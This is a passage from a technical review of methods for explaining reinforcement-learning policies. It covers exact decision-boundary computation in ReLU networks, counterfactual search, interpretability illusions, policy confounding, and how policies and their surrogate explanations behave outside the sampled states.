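$$(w_{i,q} - w_{j,q}) \cdot s + b_{i,q} - b_{j,q} = 0,$$

which is a flat surface. The decision boundary consists of the parts of these surfaces that lie inside their own regions and where no other action scores higher. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks*, describe the boundary in this way, as a finite set of flat pieces, and also give the distance from a state to a piece.

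A toy policy with one ReLU unit is small enough to solve by hand. It pushes right if

$$g(\theta, \dot\theta) = \dot\theta + \max(0, \theta) > 0.$$

For a pole leaning right, the boundary is the line $\theta + \dot\theta = 0$. For a pole leaning left, it is $\dot\theta = 0$. If a pole leans right by 0.1 and is not moving, $g = 0.1$, so the agent pushes right. The nearest point on the first piece of the boundary is $(0.05, -0.05)$, at a distance of $0.1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.071$. The nearest point on the second is $(0, 0)$, at a distance of 0.1. The smallest change that flips the action therefore takes the state just past $(0.05, -0.05)$. A linear formula fitted only to poles leaning right would describe the first piece perfectly but be wrong about the second.

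*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes such boundaries for full-sized networks on a bounded two-dimensional slice of the input space. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines cut the slice into polygons. Within each polygon the first layer is affine, so the second layer's units also switch along straight lines, which cut the polygon further. The program repeats this for each later layer. Finally, it draws the line in each polygon where the output is zero or, for two actions, where their scores are equal. For a one-layer network with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. The user chooses the slice, so it can include states well outside the sampled range.

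A slice of CartPole must fix two of the four features or tie them to the others. A slice with the cart stationary at the centre would show exactly how the action depends on the pole, but nothing about a cart near the edge. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by listing every linear region in a bounded box. It starts in one region, uses linear programming to find which faces lead to neighbouring regions, and crosses those faces in breadth-first order. It works like STACHE, with linear regions in place of states.

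The difficulty is the number of regions. One layer of $m$ units divides a $d$-dimensional box into at most $\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i}$ regions. Wei and colleagues trained networks with a single layer of 64 units on small synthetic datasets and counted the regions in a box where each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1.

| Inputs | Regions found | Upper bound for 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 742 | 2,081 |
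| 3 | 15,800 | 43,745 |
| 4 | 188,312 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 2,149,855 | 8,303,633 |

Each extra input multiplied the number of regions by more than ten. With four inputs, the same number as CartPole, a network with four layers of 32 units had 2,294,901 regions. These networks were classifiers, but policy networks have the same geometry. A computer can handle a few million regions, but listing every region of a typical network for LunarLander, which has eight inputs, would probably be impractical.

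### Computing only the part that matters

Most questions about a policy can be answered without listing every region. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) start in the region that contains the agent's current state. To explain why the agent chose its action, they list the inequalities that define the part of the region where the policy chooses that action, and use linear programs to remove the redundant ones. To explain why it did not choose another action, they move from region to region until they reach one where the policy chooses the other action. Both explanations are exact, but the first such region may not contain the nearest state where the policy chooses the other action, because regions vary in size.

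Duan and colleagues likewise refine the network's description only where a question requires it. If a user asks whether the agent pushes right in every state in a certain box, the program returns a proof, a counterexample or, if it runs out of computing budget, "unknown". Another approach follows the boundary and ignores regions that it does not cross. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this for neural networks that mark the edge of a robot's safe states, and also trains the networks to have fewer regions along that edge. If a policy's boundary has several separate parts, such a search needs a starting point on each one.

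None of these shortcuts removes the worst case. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that exact checks can take exponentially many steps, because verifying piecewise-linear networks is NP-hard.

In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) trained PPO policies with 32 to 192 hidden units on four simulated locomotion tasks, and counted exactly how many linear regions the agent crossed per unit of distance. Along the trained agent's own path, this density rose by only about 50% during training, and it was in the same range along paths produced by random actions. The networks therefore seem about as finely divided where the trained agent does not go, at least in states that random actions can reach from a normal start, so an exact description of a policy along its usual path may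 not be easy to extend to those states. Actions in these tasks are continuous, so crossing into a new region changes the formula for the action but does not necessarily mean crossing a decision boundary.

### Following the gradient to a nearby boundary

For an agent that sees images, exact search is usually infeasible, but a program can still look for a nearby boundary by following the gradient. It calculates how each pixel affects the agent's preference for another action and adjusts the image a little at a time until the agent's choice changes. With an ordinary network, the adjustment often looks like faint noise and doesn't help a person understand the choice.

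In *Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality*, Woods, Grushin and colleagues (2024) deal with this during training. Their agent is based on MuZero, a system that learns its own model of a game and plans with it. They add a penalty for outputs that change steeply with the input, so that only larger and more meaningful changes to the image will change the agent's action. They call the altered images adversarial explanations.

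In the Atari game Beamrider, the agent gave moving right a 97% probability when an obstacle approached from the left. The program removed the obstacle when it searched for an image that would make the agent move left, and added new obstacles in front of the ship when it searched for one that would strengthen the agent's preference for moving right. In another case, the program strengthened a preference for moving left by changing the sector number in the on-screen text. The researchers had not expected that number to matter, and a person choosing states by hand might never have tried changing it.

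Unlike STACHE, this search is not guaranteed to find the nearest image that produces a different action. A gradient can lead to one part of the boundary and miss a closer part, so the search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. The explanations also describe a network that the researchers had modified. It scored about as well as the original (9,135 against 9,274 points), but changing its policy by a given amount took a perturbation 1.81 times as large, so its boundaries were in different places. The method therefore cannot simply be applied to an agent already in use. The only evidence that the images help people is a handful of examples, with no user trials.

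### What direct queries cost

STACHE's search takes far more computation when there are many factors. If the starting state is far from any edge, 681 states lie within five steps of it with four numerical factors, and about 22.7 million with 38. The shorter version of the search helps when a counterfactual is close by, but a very stable decision has none nearby.

Which change counts as "smallest" also depends partly on the user's choice of factors. In Taxi, moving the passenger to a landmark on the far side of the grid counts as one step because the location is categorical. If the user recorded the passenger's row and column instead, the same change would count as several steps and would no longer be a minimal counterfactual for the pickup. In MiniGrid, a half turn counts the same as a quarter turn. The toy CartPole calculation had a similar problem because it added radians to radians per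 second as if they were the same unit. Querying the policy still gives its correct action in each state, whichever factors the user chooses.

A complete answer may also be too long to read. Elashkin and Grumberg display the 125-state region as 20 coloured grids, one for each combination of passenger and destination. One more factor with ten values would make 200 grids. As Woods, Ryan and Alexander point out, an explanation with thousands of steps is of little use to someone who cannot take it in. A person could summarize the 188,312 regions of a small network in a short rule, but that rule would again be a surrogate. Comparing it with the exact regions would at least show where it was wrong, including outside the visited states.

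Finally, some of the queried states are impossible. Only 404 of Taxi's 500 states are reachable, because the passenger is never waiting at their own destination except in the four states that follow a successful drop-off. Removing the impossible states from the search undermines the proof. Suppose the passenger is at landmark R and wants to go to Y, and the nearest counterfactual swaps the two. The distance is 2, but changing either factor first puts the passenger at their own destination. Without those intermediate states, the search needs at least three steps to reach the swap and may report a more distant counterfactual as the nearest. It is safer to let the search pass through impossible states but leave them out of the results, continuing past any where the policy chooses a different action.

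Another option is to search only states that the agent could reach from its current one. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared three such methods with a generative network, which produces counterfactuals directly. The agent's task was to move bikes between five rental stations, and each state had 38 features. All the counterfactuals from the three searches were plausible, while 18% of the generative network's broke a basic rule, such as a station holding more bikes than it has room for. But the searches took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, compared with under a millisecond for the generative network once trained, and they needed a simulator that could restart from any chosen state. They also miss any state the simulator cannot reach. If the operator later enlarges a station, the searches can cover the new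 states only after someone has updated the simulator.

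## The sceptical view: agreement on visited states does not settle behaviour elsewhere

Anyone who can query a policy can check an explanation of it in any state, but few surrogates are checked this way. Researchers usually fit them to recorded episodes and measure their fidelity on more episodes of the same kind. Readers may then assume that the surrogates also match the policy in other states, and sceptics object to that assumption.

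### Many policies fit the same records

Suppose a task has finitely many states, and let $U$ be the states an agent never visits. A policy that differs from the agent's only in $U$ produces the same records, because neither policy ever has to act there. With $|A|$ actions available in each unvisited state, $|A|^{|U|}$ policies fit the records equally well. Taxi has six actions and 96 unreachable states, so even if an agent visits every reachable state, $6^{96}$ (about $5 \times 10^{74}$) policies fit its records.

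A surrogate fitted only to the records is the same for all of these policies. In any one unvisited state, a fraction $1/|A|$ of them choose the surrogate's action, so its average fidelity over all of them is

$$\overline{F}_U = \frac{1}{|A|},$$

which is no better than guessing. This is true of every surrogate, however well it fits the visited states.

Neural networks can differ in this way too. We can add $c\max(0, \theta - 0.2095)$ to a CartPole network's score for pushing left. The term is zero in every state where the agent has to act, so no ordinary episode could reveal it. But if $c$ is large enough, the network will push left when the pole is at 0.3 radians, whatever it did there before.

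Training, however, favours some networks in this set over others, and a network often outputs the same action in neighbouring states, so a surrogate may do much better than guessing just outside the sampled range. This defence relies on knowledge about networks and gets no support from the fidelity score, because a score from recorded episodes supports predictions only about further episodes of the same kind. The sceptical argument also has less force against VIPER and ORCAID, which query the network for its action in some states it did not visit, and it has none against direct queries.

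So the argument shows that a faithful-looking surrogate could be wrong elsewhere, but not how often this happens with networks that people actually train.

### A test on language models

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this on small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks learned to continue strings made from 20 types of bracket, in which each closing bracket had to match the most recent bracket still open. The training strings nested brackets up to 10 deep. The string so far corresponds to a state and the next symbol to an action, although these networks learned from example strings, not from rewards.

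A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier symbols matter at each position. It compares a vector for the current position (the query) with vectors for the earlier ones (the keys) and draws most heavily on the best matches. In these networks, the second layer's attention finds the bracket that needs closing. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

- Singular value decomposition (SVD) kept only the few directions in which the keys and queries varied most.
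- Clustering replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small number of typical vectors.
- One-hot attention put all the weight on the single best match.

SVD and clustering were based on 1,000 training strings, while one-hot attention needed no data.

The original networks made no mistakes on new strings with familiar bracket patterns and almost none on unfamiliar patterns. When the nesting went deeper than in training, they were right about 75% of the time. (These scores count only closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners.)

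The SVD version, which kept four of the 32 dimensions, made the same predictions as the original model on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns its predictions diverged considerably from the original's, even though the original still made almost no mistakes. Clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone who relied on these simplified models would have expected the original to fail in cases where it did not.

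One-hot attention had the opposite fault with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the original and so would have led people to expect too much of the original. It stayed faithful on unfamiliar patterns, which shows that a simplification can pass one test on new data and fail another.

Friedman and colleagues also trained larger Transformers to predict the next character in Java code, then used SVD to simplify one attention head (one of several attention mechanisms in each layer) at a time. The simplified and original networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest for characters in names that had already appeared in the same function. For one head, agreement on these characters was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding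 code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

Part of the cause may be that networks represent some of the features they use more strongly than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a network on 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned both tasks perfectly, but the easier feature, the single input's value, accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. The harder feature was practically invisible in a plot of the two main directions of variation. A method that keeps only the main directions could easily discard it.

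For a gap to appear only on new data, the discarded feature must matter there but matter little on familiar data. In the bracket networks, that feature may have been the exact nesting depth. The SVD version seems to have kept track of whether a depth was odd or even but lost finer differences. With eight dimensions, it failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original network often succeeded.

These results do not give an error rate for policy surrogates, because the researchers simplified only one part of a network, while a decision tree replaces the whole network. The researchers expect that simplifying more parts at once might widen the gaps.

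### Policies that create their own correlations

The researchers chose the strings used to train the bracket networks, but an agent's own actions determine which states it visits. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that a policy can therefore create a correlation between features and then come to rely on it, which they call policy confounding.

In their main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the other end. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember it. After training, the agent takes an upper path if the signal is green and a lower path if it is purple. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal.

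The researchers tested their agents in a version of the maze with a patch of ice that pushes an agent from one path to the other. An agent that remembers the signal can still choose the correct goal, but one that relies on its location will choose the wrong one.

Now suppose that someone wants to explain the agent's choice of goal from records of the ordinary maze. Two simple rules fit perfectly.

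| Signal | Path | When it occurs | Goal by the signal rule | Goal by the path rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | upper | ordinary episodes | green | green |
| purple | lower | ordinary episodes | purple | purple |
| green | lower | after slipping | green | purple |
| purple | upper | after slipping | purple | green |

Both rules have a fidelity of 100% on ordinary episodes. On-manifold Shapley credits would not help choose between them either, as in the earlier example with two features that were always equal. A researcher would probably prefer the signal rule, because it describes what the agent is supposed to do.

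Suau and colleagues define the problem with a tool from causal inference. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the features that an agent keeps track of. The policy $\pi$ confounds them if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in states that the policy visits and that share these features. On the right, $\mathrm{do}$ means that someone sets the features by hand, so every state that shares them counts, visited or not. If the agent keeps track only of its location, arriving at the green goal always earns 1 under its usual policy. But if someone places it there, the reward is 1 or $-1$, depending on the signal.

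In the experiments, PPO agents at first improved on both versions of the maze, but their return on the icy version fell again as they settled on fixed paths. The researchers also inspected the networks and found that they ignored information they needed. DQN agents, which also train on records of their earlier attempts, learned to do well on both versions. They continued to do well on the icy version with 100,000 steps in memory, but with 10,000 their return there fell unless they kept taking random actions 10% of the time.

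PPO and DQN are thus a real example of underdetermination. Both kinds of agent solve the ordinary maze, and if they settle on the same paths, their records are identical. Any surrogate fitted to those records would also be identical, even though one agent uses the signal and the other apparently uses its location. DQN learned the better rule from the varied attempts in its memory, but recordings of the finished agent lack that variety.

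The problem also arises when the agent does not need memory. In another of the mazes, the agent observes its column and row at every step, but its best route stays in the top row. PPO learned to ignore the row and failed when an obstacle forced the agent down into the other row. A regression fitted to the usual route could not estimate a coefficient for the row, because the row never changes there.

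All these mazes are tiny. Suau and colleagues built them to illustrate the theory and did not try to measure how common policy confounding is in realistic tasks.

### Matching the policy and performing well

Whether an explanation still matches the policy in new states is separate from whether the policy still performs well there. In the icy maze, the explanation can match or fail to match the policy, whether the policy performs well or badly.

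| What the agent relies on | Explanation | Explanation matches the agent on ice | Agent reaches the right goal on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| signal | signal rule | yes | yes |
| signal | path rule | no | yes |
| path | path rule | yes | no |
| path | signal rule | no | no |

Much of the evidence that sceptics cite concerns only the last column. In an early example from 2018, Witty and colleagues rebuilt the Atari game Amidar so that they could change its state before play began. The player earns points by walking along every line segment of a grid while avoiding five enemies. When the researchers marked a single segment as already complete, a trained DQN agent earned about a tenth of its usual reward, even though the game was slightly closer to being won. After changes of this kind, or from a new starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. Agents that had begun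 each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much in the modified games.

The problem persists in algorithms developed since 2018. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested newer agents on Atari games that they had made easier, for example by stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. People who had practised the original games scored higher on 13 of 15 modified ones. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep-learning agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of them.

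Neither study tested whether an explanation still matched its agent. In the Amidar study, however, the network consistently overestimated its return from unfamiliar states, and by more than in ordinary play. VIPER uses such estimates to weight states by importance, so its weights could be misleading for unfamiliar states.

Policies sometimes perform well far beyond their training. In *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study an agent that searches an infinite grid for a goal. The agent cannot see where it is and is told only whether each move took it closer ("warm") or further away ("cold"). They calculated good actions for starting points within three steps of the goal, stored them by the agent's most recent moves and observations, and tested the resulting policy up to 50 steps away.

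Remembering about four moves worked best. With only one or two, the agent could not tell which direction was right. With more than four, it met sequences in the larger task that were missing from its table, so it had to act at random. With a suitable memory, its mistakes increased with distance, but not as a share of it.

Mustakim and Lehnert also prove a limit on how much return a policy can lose in the larger task if it groups many histories into a few abstract states:

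$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi^\phi) \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Bigl(\|\varepsilon_r^{\phi}\|_d + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\phi}\|_d + \|\varepsilon_r^{\text{OOD}}\|_{\bar d} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p^{\text{OOD}}\|_{\bar d}\Bigr).$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted return in the test task, $\pi^\star$ is the best policy, $\pi^\phi$ is the policy that uses abstract states, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The first two terms measure how much the grouping distorts rewards ($r$) and transitions ($p$). The other two measure how much the grouped training task differs from the grouped test task. The weights $d$ are how often each policy visits each situation in the test task, and $\bar d$ sums them by abstract state.

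These weights explain why a small set of abstract states is not enough by itself. The maze agent that forgets the signal has also simplified its task, and it loses nothing on its usual paths. But if someone showed it a green signal and then started it on the lower path, the forgotten signal would matter, and the first two terms would be large. A simplification carries over to a new task only if what it leaves out is also unimportant there.

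An explanation in terms of the right abstract states could also hold in unseen states. A rule about recent warm and cold moves applies at any distance from the goal, while a list of actions by grid position has no entry for a position 50 steps away. In these experiments, the researchers chose the abstraction and the policy was a lookup table, so they knew what the policy used. With a trained network, they would first have to find out which abstraction, if any, it had learned.

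### How an explanation exposed a shortcut in Pong

An explanation can be valuable when a policy will fail in new states, because revealing that the agent relies on a shortcut lets people predict the failure. The best evidence for this reply to the sceptics comes from Atari Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots that people can inspect at every stage. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as distances, and passes these to a decision tree that chooses the action.

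The tree starts out as a surrogate for a small neural network. The researchers train the network to choose actions from the relations, then use VIPER to turn it into a tree. But the finished agent plays the game with the tree instead of the network, so the tree describes exactly how the relations determine the agent's action.

In the published Pong example, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the opponent's paddle and that of the ball was 99.6%. An agent can therefore play well by following the opponent's paddle, but should fail if the opponent stops tracking the ball or disappears from view.

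To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made two versions of the game, one in which the opponent played on but was invisible, and another in which it stood still after returning the ball. According to Blüml and colleagues, the second version uses a program that keeps overwriting the opponent's position in the game's memory with the previous value while the ball travels towards the agent.

With the opponent hidden, the SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play. The scores of ordinary deep-network agents, which learned directly from the screen, fell just as far. The researchers had also produced post-hoc explanations for those networks in the form of importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect the decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and showed no sign of the failure.

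Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because the empty space where a paddle should be is unfamiliar and could confuse even an agent that does not rely on the paddle's position. The version with the motionless opponent is a better test because every object stays visible and only the combination of positions is new. Blüml and colleagues report that performance drops in that version too. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) provides separate evidence of the same flaw in a network trained to have few connections.

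Delfosse and colleagues then removed the opponent from the SCoBot's inputs, along with some properties they considered irrelevant, and retrained it. The new agent could play both the ordinary game and the one with the invisible opponent. In ordinary Pong it averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agent with all the inputs, so nobody could have detected the shortcut from these scores.

In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, tree-based SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 modified games but more on the other 6. The tree still described the agent exactly in all 15, including the games the agent played badly.

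The case for surrogates is weaker. The deep networks were separate agents from the tree and had different inputs, so the tree did not explain them. It suggested a weakness that they might share, and they also did badly in the altered game. If someone had fitted a tree to one of those networks' recorded games, that tree could have used the ball's height instead of the opponent's and still matched almost as many of the network's actions. It would have looked reassuring but predicted the wrong behaviour once the opponent stood still. To tell a tree that uses the ball's height from one that uses the opponent's, a researcher would have to compare both trees' actions with the network's in the altered game, but Delfosse and colleagues compared only scores.

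## What the policy and its explanation each do beyond the sampled range

Someone who uses a surrogate outside the sampled range is relying on its extrapolation to agree with the network's. How likely they are to agree depends on the types of surrogate and network, and we can work out part of the answer for the common types.

A policy with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose it chooses action 1 when the score difference

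$$g(x) = x - 2\max(0,\, x-3)$$

is positive, and action 0 otherwise. Up to $x = 3$ the ReLU unit is off and $g(x) = x$. Beyond 3, $g(x) = 6 - x$, so the policy switches back to action 0 at $x = 6$. If the agent visits only states between $-2$ and 2, the obvious surrogate is "action 1 if $x > 0$", and its fidelity is 100%. On states spread evenly from $-10$ to 10, the rule is wrong from 6 onwards and its fidelity is 80%. On a range from $-L$ to $L$, with $L$ at least 6, it is

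$$F(L) = 1 - \frac{L-6}{2L} = \frac12 + \frac{3}{L},$$

which comes to 53% at $L = 100$ and tends to 50%.

### Why a ReLU network settles on one action

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a result about classifiers that also applies to policies with a finite set of actions. It concerns rays, straight lines that extend forever in one direction from the origin.

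A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, and each is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A ray that has left a region therefore cannot come back to it. It crosses finitely many borders and then stays in one last region, where the score of each action $a$ is

$$f_a(\alpha s) = \alpha\, v_a \cdot s + b_a.$$

Here $s$ is the direction of the ray, $\alpha$ is how far along it the state lies, and $v_a$ and $b_a$ are fixed for that region. The difference between two actions' scores is linear in $\alpha$, so it changes sign at most once more. Beyond some distance, the chosen action therefore stays the same, except on rays where two actions remain tied however far the ray extends. Such rays are a negligible share of all rays if no two actions have the same coefficients.

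The argument also works from any other starting state, so it covers a cart that moves further and further left while the other features stay fixed. But it does not give the distance at which the policy settles on one action, or which action that is.

In the example, the policy settles on action 0 in both directions, while the rule settles on action 1 to the right and action 0 to the left. They agree in one of the two directions, so fidelity approaches 50%. With more features, fidelity over a growing ball of states approaches the fraction of directions in which the policy and the surrogate settle on the same action.

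All this applies only when inputs can grow without limit. In CartPole, the position and angle limits end the episode early on most rays, and the network may have more boundaries before the point where it settles. The exact methods described earlier can find those boundaries within a bounded range.

### Confidence is a poor warning

One might hope that a policy would at least become unsure of itself where its explanation stops being reliable. For a policy that turns scores into probabilities with the usual softmax formula, the probability of the settled action $k$ is

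$$P(k \mid \alpha s) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} \exp\bigl(\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot s + b_l - b_k\bigr)}.$$

Since $k$ has the steepest score, every $(v_l - v_k)\cdot s$ is negative, so the exponential terms vanish as $\alpha$ grows and the probability tends to 1. This fails if the leading actions have identical coefficients in the last region, for example because all the units in the final hidden layer are off. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network. A DQN agent has no probabilities, but the gap between its Q-values grows in the same way.

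If the policy in the example gives action 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$, its confidence looks like this:

| $x$ | −10 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(x)$ | −10 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −4 | −14 |
| Policy's action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) | 0 | 0 |
| Action by the rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of the policy's action | >99.9% | 88% | 88% | 95% | 50% | 98% | >99.9% |

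At $x = 10$, where the rule is wrong, the policy is more confident than anywhere in the sampled range.

Hein and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by multiplying random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. They always reached that confidence, with a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for three networks trained on colour images. Most of the scaled images had impossible pixel values. On noise with ordinary pixel values, the digit network's average confidence was only 46%.

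*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports a seemingly opposite pattern. As inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant close to the best guess that ignores the input. The two findings are compatible. In the table, confidence falls from 95% to 50% between $x = 3$ and $x = 6$, then climbs again, so tests at moderate and large distances would show different trends. The rule would still be wrong if the policy became constant, because the rule gives different actions on the two sides.

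### Tanh units, normalised inputs and the defaults

Some networks use the tanh function in place of ReLU. It levels off at $-1$ and 1, so along almost every ray the first layer's outputs approach fixed values, and so do the scores. The policy still settles on one action unless the limits tie, but its confidence stops short of 1. For instance, a policy with the score difference

$$h(x) = \tanh(x) - \tanh(x-6) - 1$$

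switches at almost exactly 0 and 6, just as $g$ does. Its confidence tends to 73% in both directions. The rule "$x > 0$" does as badly as before.

Which case applies depends on the software. Stable-Baselines3, the library Qian and colleagues used to train their agents, gives PPO, A2C and DQN two hidden layers of 64 units each when the state is a list of numbers. By default, the hidden units are tanh for PPO and A2C and ReLU for DQN. With these settings, the result about confidence applies to the Q-value gap of a CartPole DQN agent, while the probabilities of a PPO or A2C agent level off.

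Inputs are normalised or clipped only if the user adds that step. The normalising code in Gymnasium subtracts a running mean from each feature and divides by the feature's standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, this only shifts and rescales the input, so a ReLU network still settles as described. But the code also updates the mean with every state it receives, so when the agent spends time in new states, the mean moves and the network receives a different number for the same state. Suppose the mean in our example was 0 during training and later drifts to 4. A state at $x = 2$ now reaches the network as a negative number, and the action changes from 1 to 0 although the weights are the same. An explanation in terms of raw features would then be wrong even inside its sampled range.

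The Stable-Baselines3 source code for *vec_normalize* has a setting that stops the updates, and the code also caps the absolute value of each observation. The cap can determine whether a surrogate extrapolates correctly. If the software caps $x$ at 5, the policy acts on $g(5) = 1$ for every larger value, so it never switches back and the rule "$x > 0$" is right everywhere. If the cap is 8, the policy acts on $g(8) = -2$ for every larger value, and the rule is wrong from 6 onwards. A published boundary formula should therefore come with the normalising constants and the cap.

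### How each surrogate continues

Surrogates settle on one action along a ray too, for simpler reasons.

| Surrogate | What it gives far outside the sample |
|---|---|
| Tree with axis-parallel cuts | The action of an outermost leaf, without limit |
| Linear boundary | The same flat surface, extended forever |
| Logistic regression | The action whose linear score rises fastest, with confidence tending to 1 |
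| Linear regression on action numbers | Numbers that grow without limit, usually beyond the list of actions |
| Voronoi cells with linear formulas | The formula of an outermost cell, which has no outer border |

A tree and a linear boundary can be the same rule when there is one feature, but with two they usually diverge outside the sample, even if they were nearly identical inside it. The earlier tree used 25 vertical strips to approximate the diagonal of a square and disagreed with it on 1% of the area. If the square runs from $-1$ to 1 in both features, the tree switches actions at a height of $-0.96$ in the rightmost strip. No further threshold follows, so it still switches at that height when the first feature is 10, where the diagonal has fallen to $-10$. On a square ten times as wide, the tree and the diagonal agree on about 80% of the area, and this share approaches 75% as the square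 grows. At least one surrogate must therefore be badly wrong about the network far outside the sample, and a fidelity score from the original square could not show which.

Linear regression on action numbers can also give a number that matches no action. In the LunarLander formula that Qian and colleagues printed for PPO, a vertical velocity of $-0.8$ with everything else at zero gives 3.96, which rounds to 4, and the game has no action 4. If the program replaces such numbers with the nearest real action, then far out along almost every ray the surrogate will choose only "do nothing" or the right engine, because those are the first and last actions on the list.

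Continuous actions have the same problem in a more visible form, since a linear formula in a leaf or cell can exceed the legal range. The networks themselves cannot send an illegal action to the environment: according to Stable-Baselines3's *Custom Policy Network*, PPO and A2C clip their actions to the limits, and three other algorithms, SAC, DDPG and TD3, squash them with a tanh function. Deproost and colleagues distilled a TD3 policy for the continuous MountainCar task, where the legal force runs from $-1$ to 1. Their leftmost cell has its reference state at position $-0.854$ and velocity $-0.003$, and its formula is

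$$F = -1.006x + 0.301v + 0.150.$$

For a stationary car at $x = -1.2$, the edge of the legal range, this gives 1.36. The same cell covers every position further left, and at $x = -10$ the formula gives 10.2. On the right, the outermost cell's formula is almost flat and gives 1.04 at $x = 10$, but the neighbouring cell's formula would give 12.7 there. The two cells' reference states are only 0.024 apart in position, so a slightly different run of the algorithm could have applied the steeper formula to everything to the right.

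A reader who sees a force of 10.2 can tell that something is wrong, but if the force is clipped to 1, it looks like an ordinary decision to accelerate right.

### How far a trend continues

A defender of surrogates could fairly call the example policy's kink at $x = 3$ contrived, since it falls just outside the data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) provides some evidence for this objection. In its experiments, ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units were trained on three simple curves with one input, and outside the data they typically continued whatever trend they had near the edge. If a policy's scores do the same, $g$ would continue as $g(x) = x$ and the rule would stay correct however far $x$ moves beyond the data.

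This is a good reason to expect agreement just outside the sampled range, but a weaker one further out. Cohan and colleagues' locomotion policies were about as finely divided along random paths as along the trained agent's own, so kinks do occur away from the usual states. A new decision boundary can also appear without a kink. Suppose that at the edge of the data action 1 scores 5 and rises by 1 per unit, while action 0 scores 2 and rises by 2. If both trends continue, action 0 overtakes action 1 3 units further out. A surrogate fitted to the chosen actions has only action 1 to learn from near that edge. One fitted to the scores could predict the switch, which is a reason to record the scores when they are available.

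Ziomek and colleagues also studied layer norm, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread. For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, they proved that a single layer norm keeps the average prediction bounded however far the input is from the data, whereas without one the average prediction grows without limit for some training sets. In their experiments, the outputs of networks with a layer norm soon levelled off. Bounded scores stop a policy's confidence from reaching 1, but they don't determine which action the policy ends up favouring.

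### Policies that become uniform away from their data

Another approach is to build the policy so that it chooses uniformly among actions in unfamiliar states. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn from expert demonstrations. The robot first imitates the expert, then improves by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the imitated policy. An ordinary network's imitation is arbitrary in states the expert never visited, so the penalty would hold the robot to arbitrary actions there. Making the imitated policy uniform in those states is meant to let the robot explore instead.

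They changed the last layer of the network. It computes features $\varphi(s)$ whose inner product for two states depends only on the distance between them, and combines these with weights that follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The action before squashing is then

$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\mu^\top \varphi(s),\; \varphi(s)^\top \Sigma\, \varphi(s)\bigr).$$

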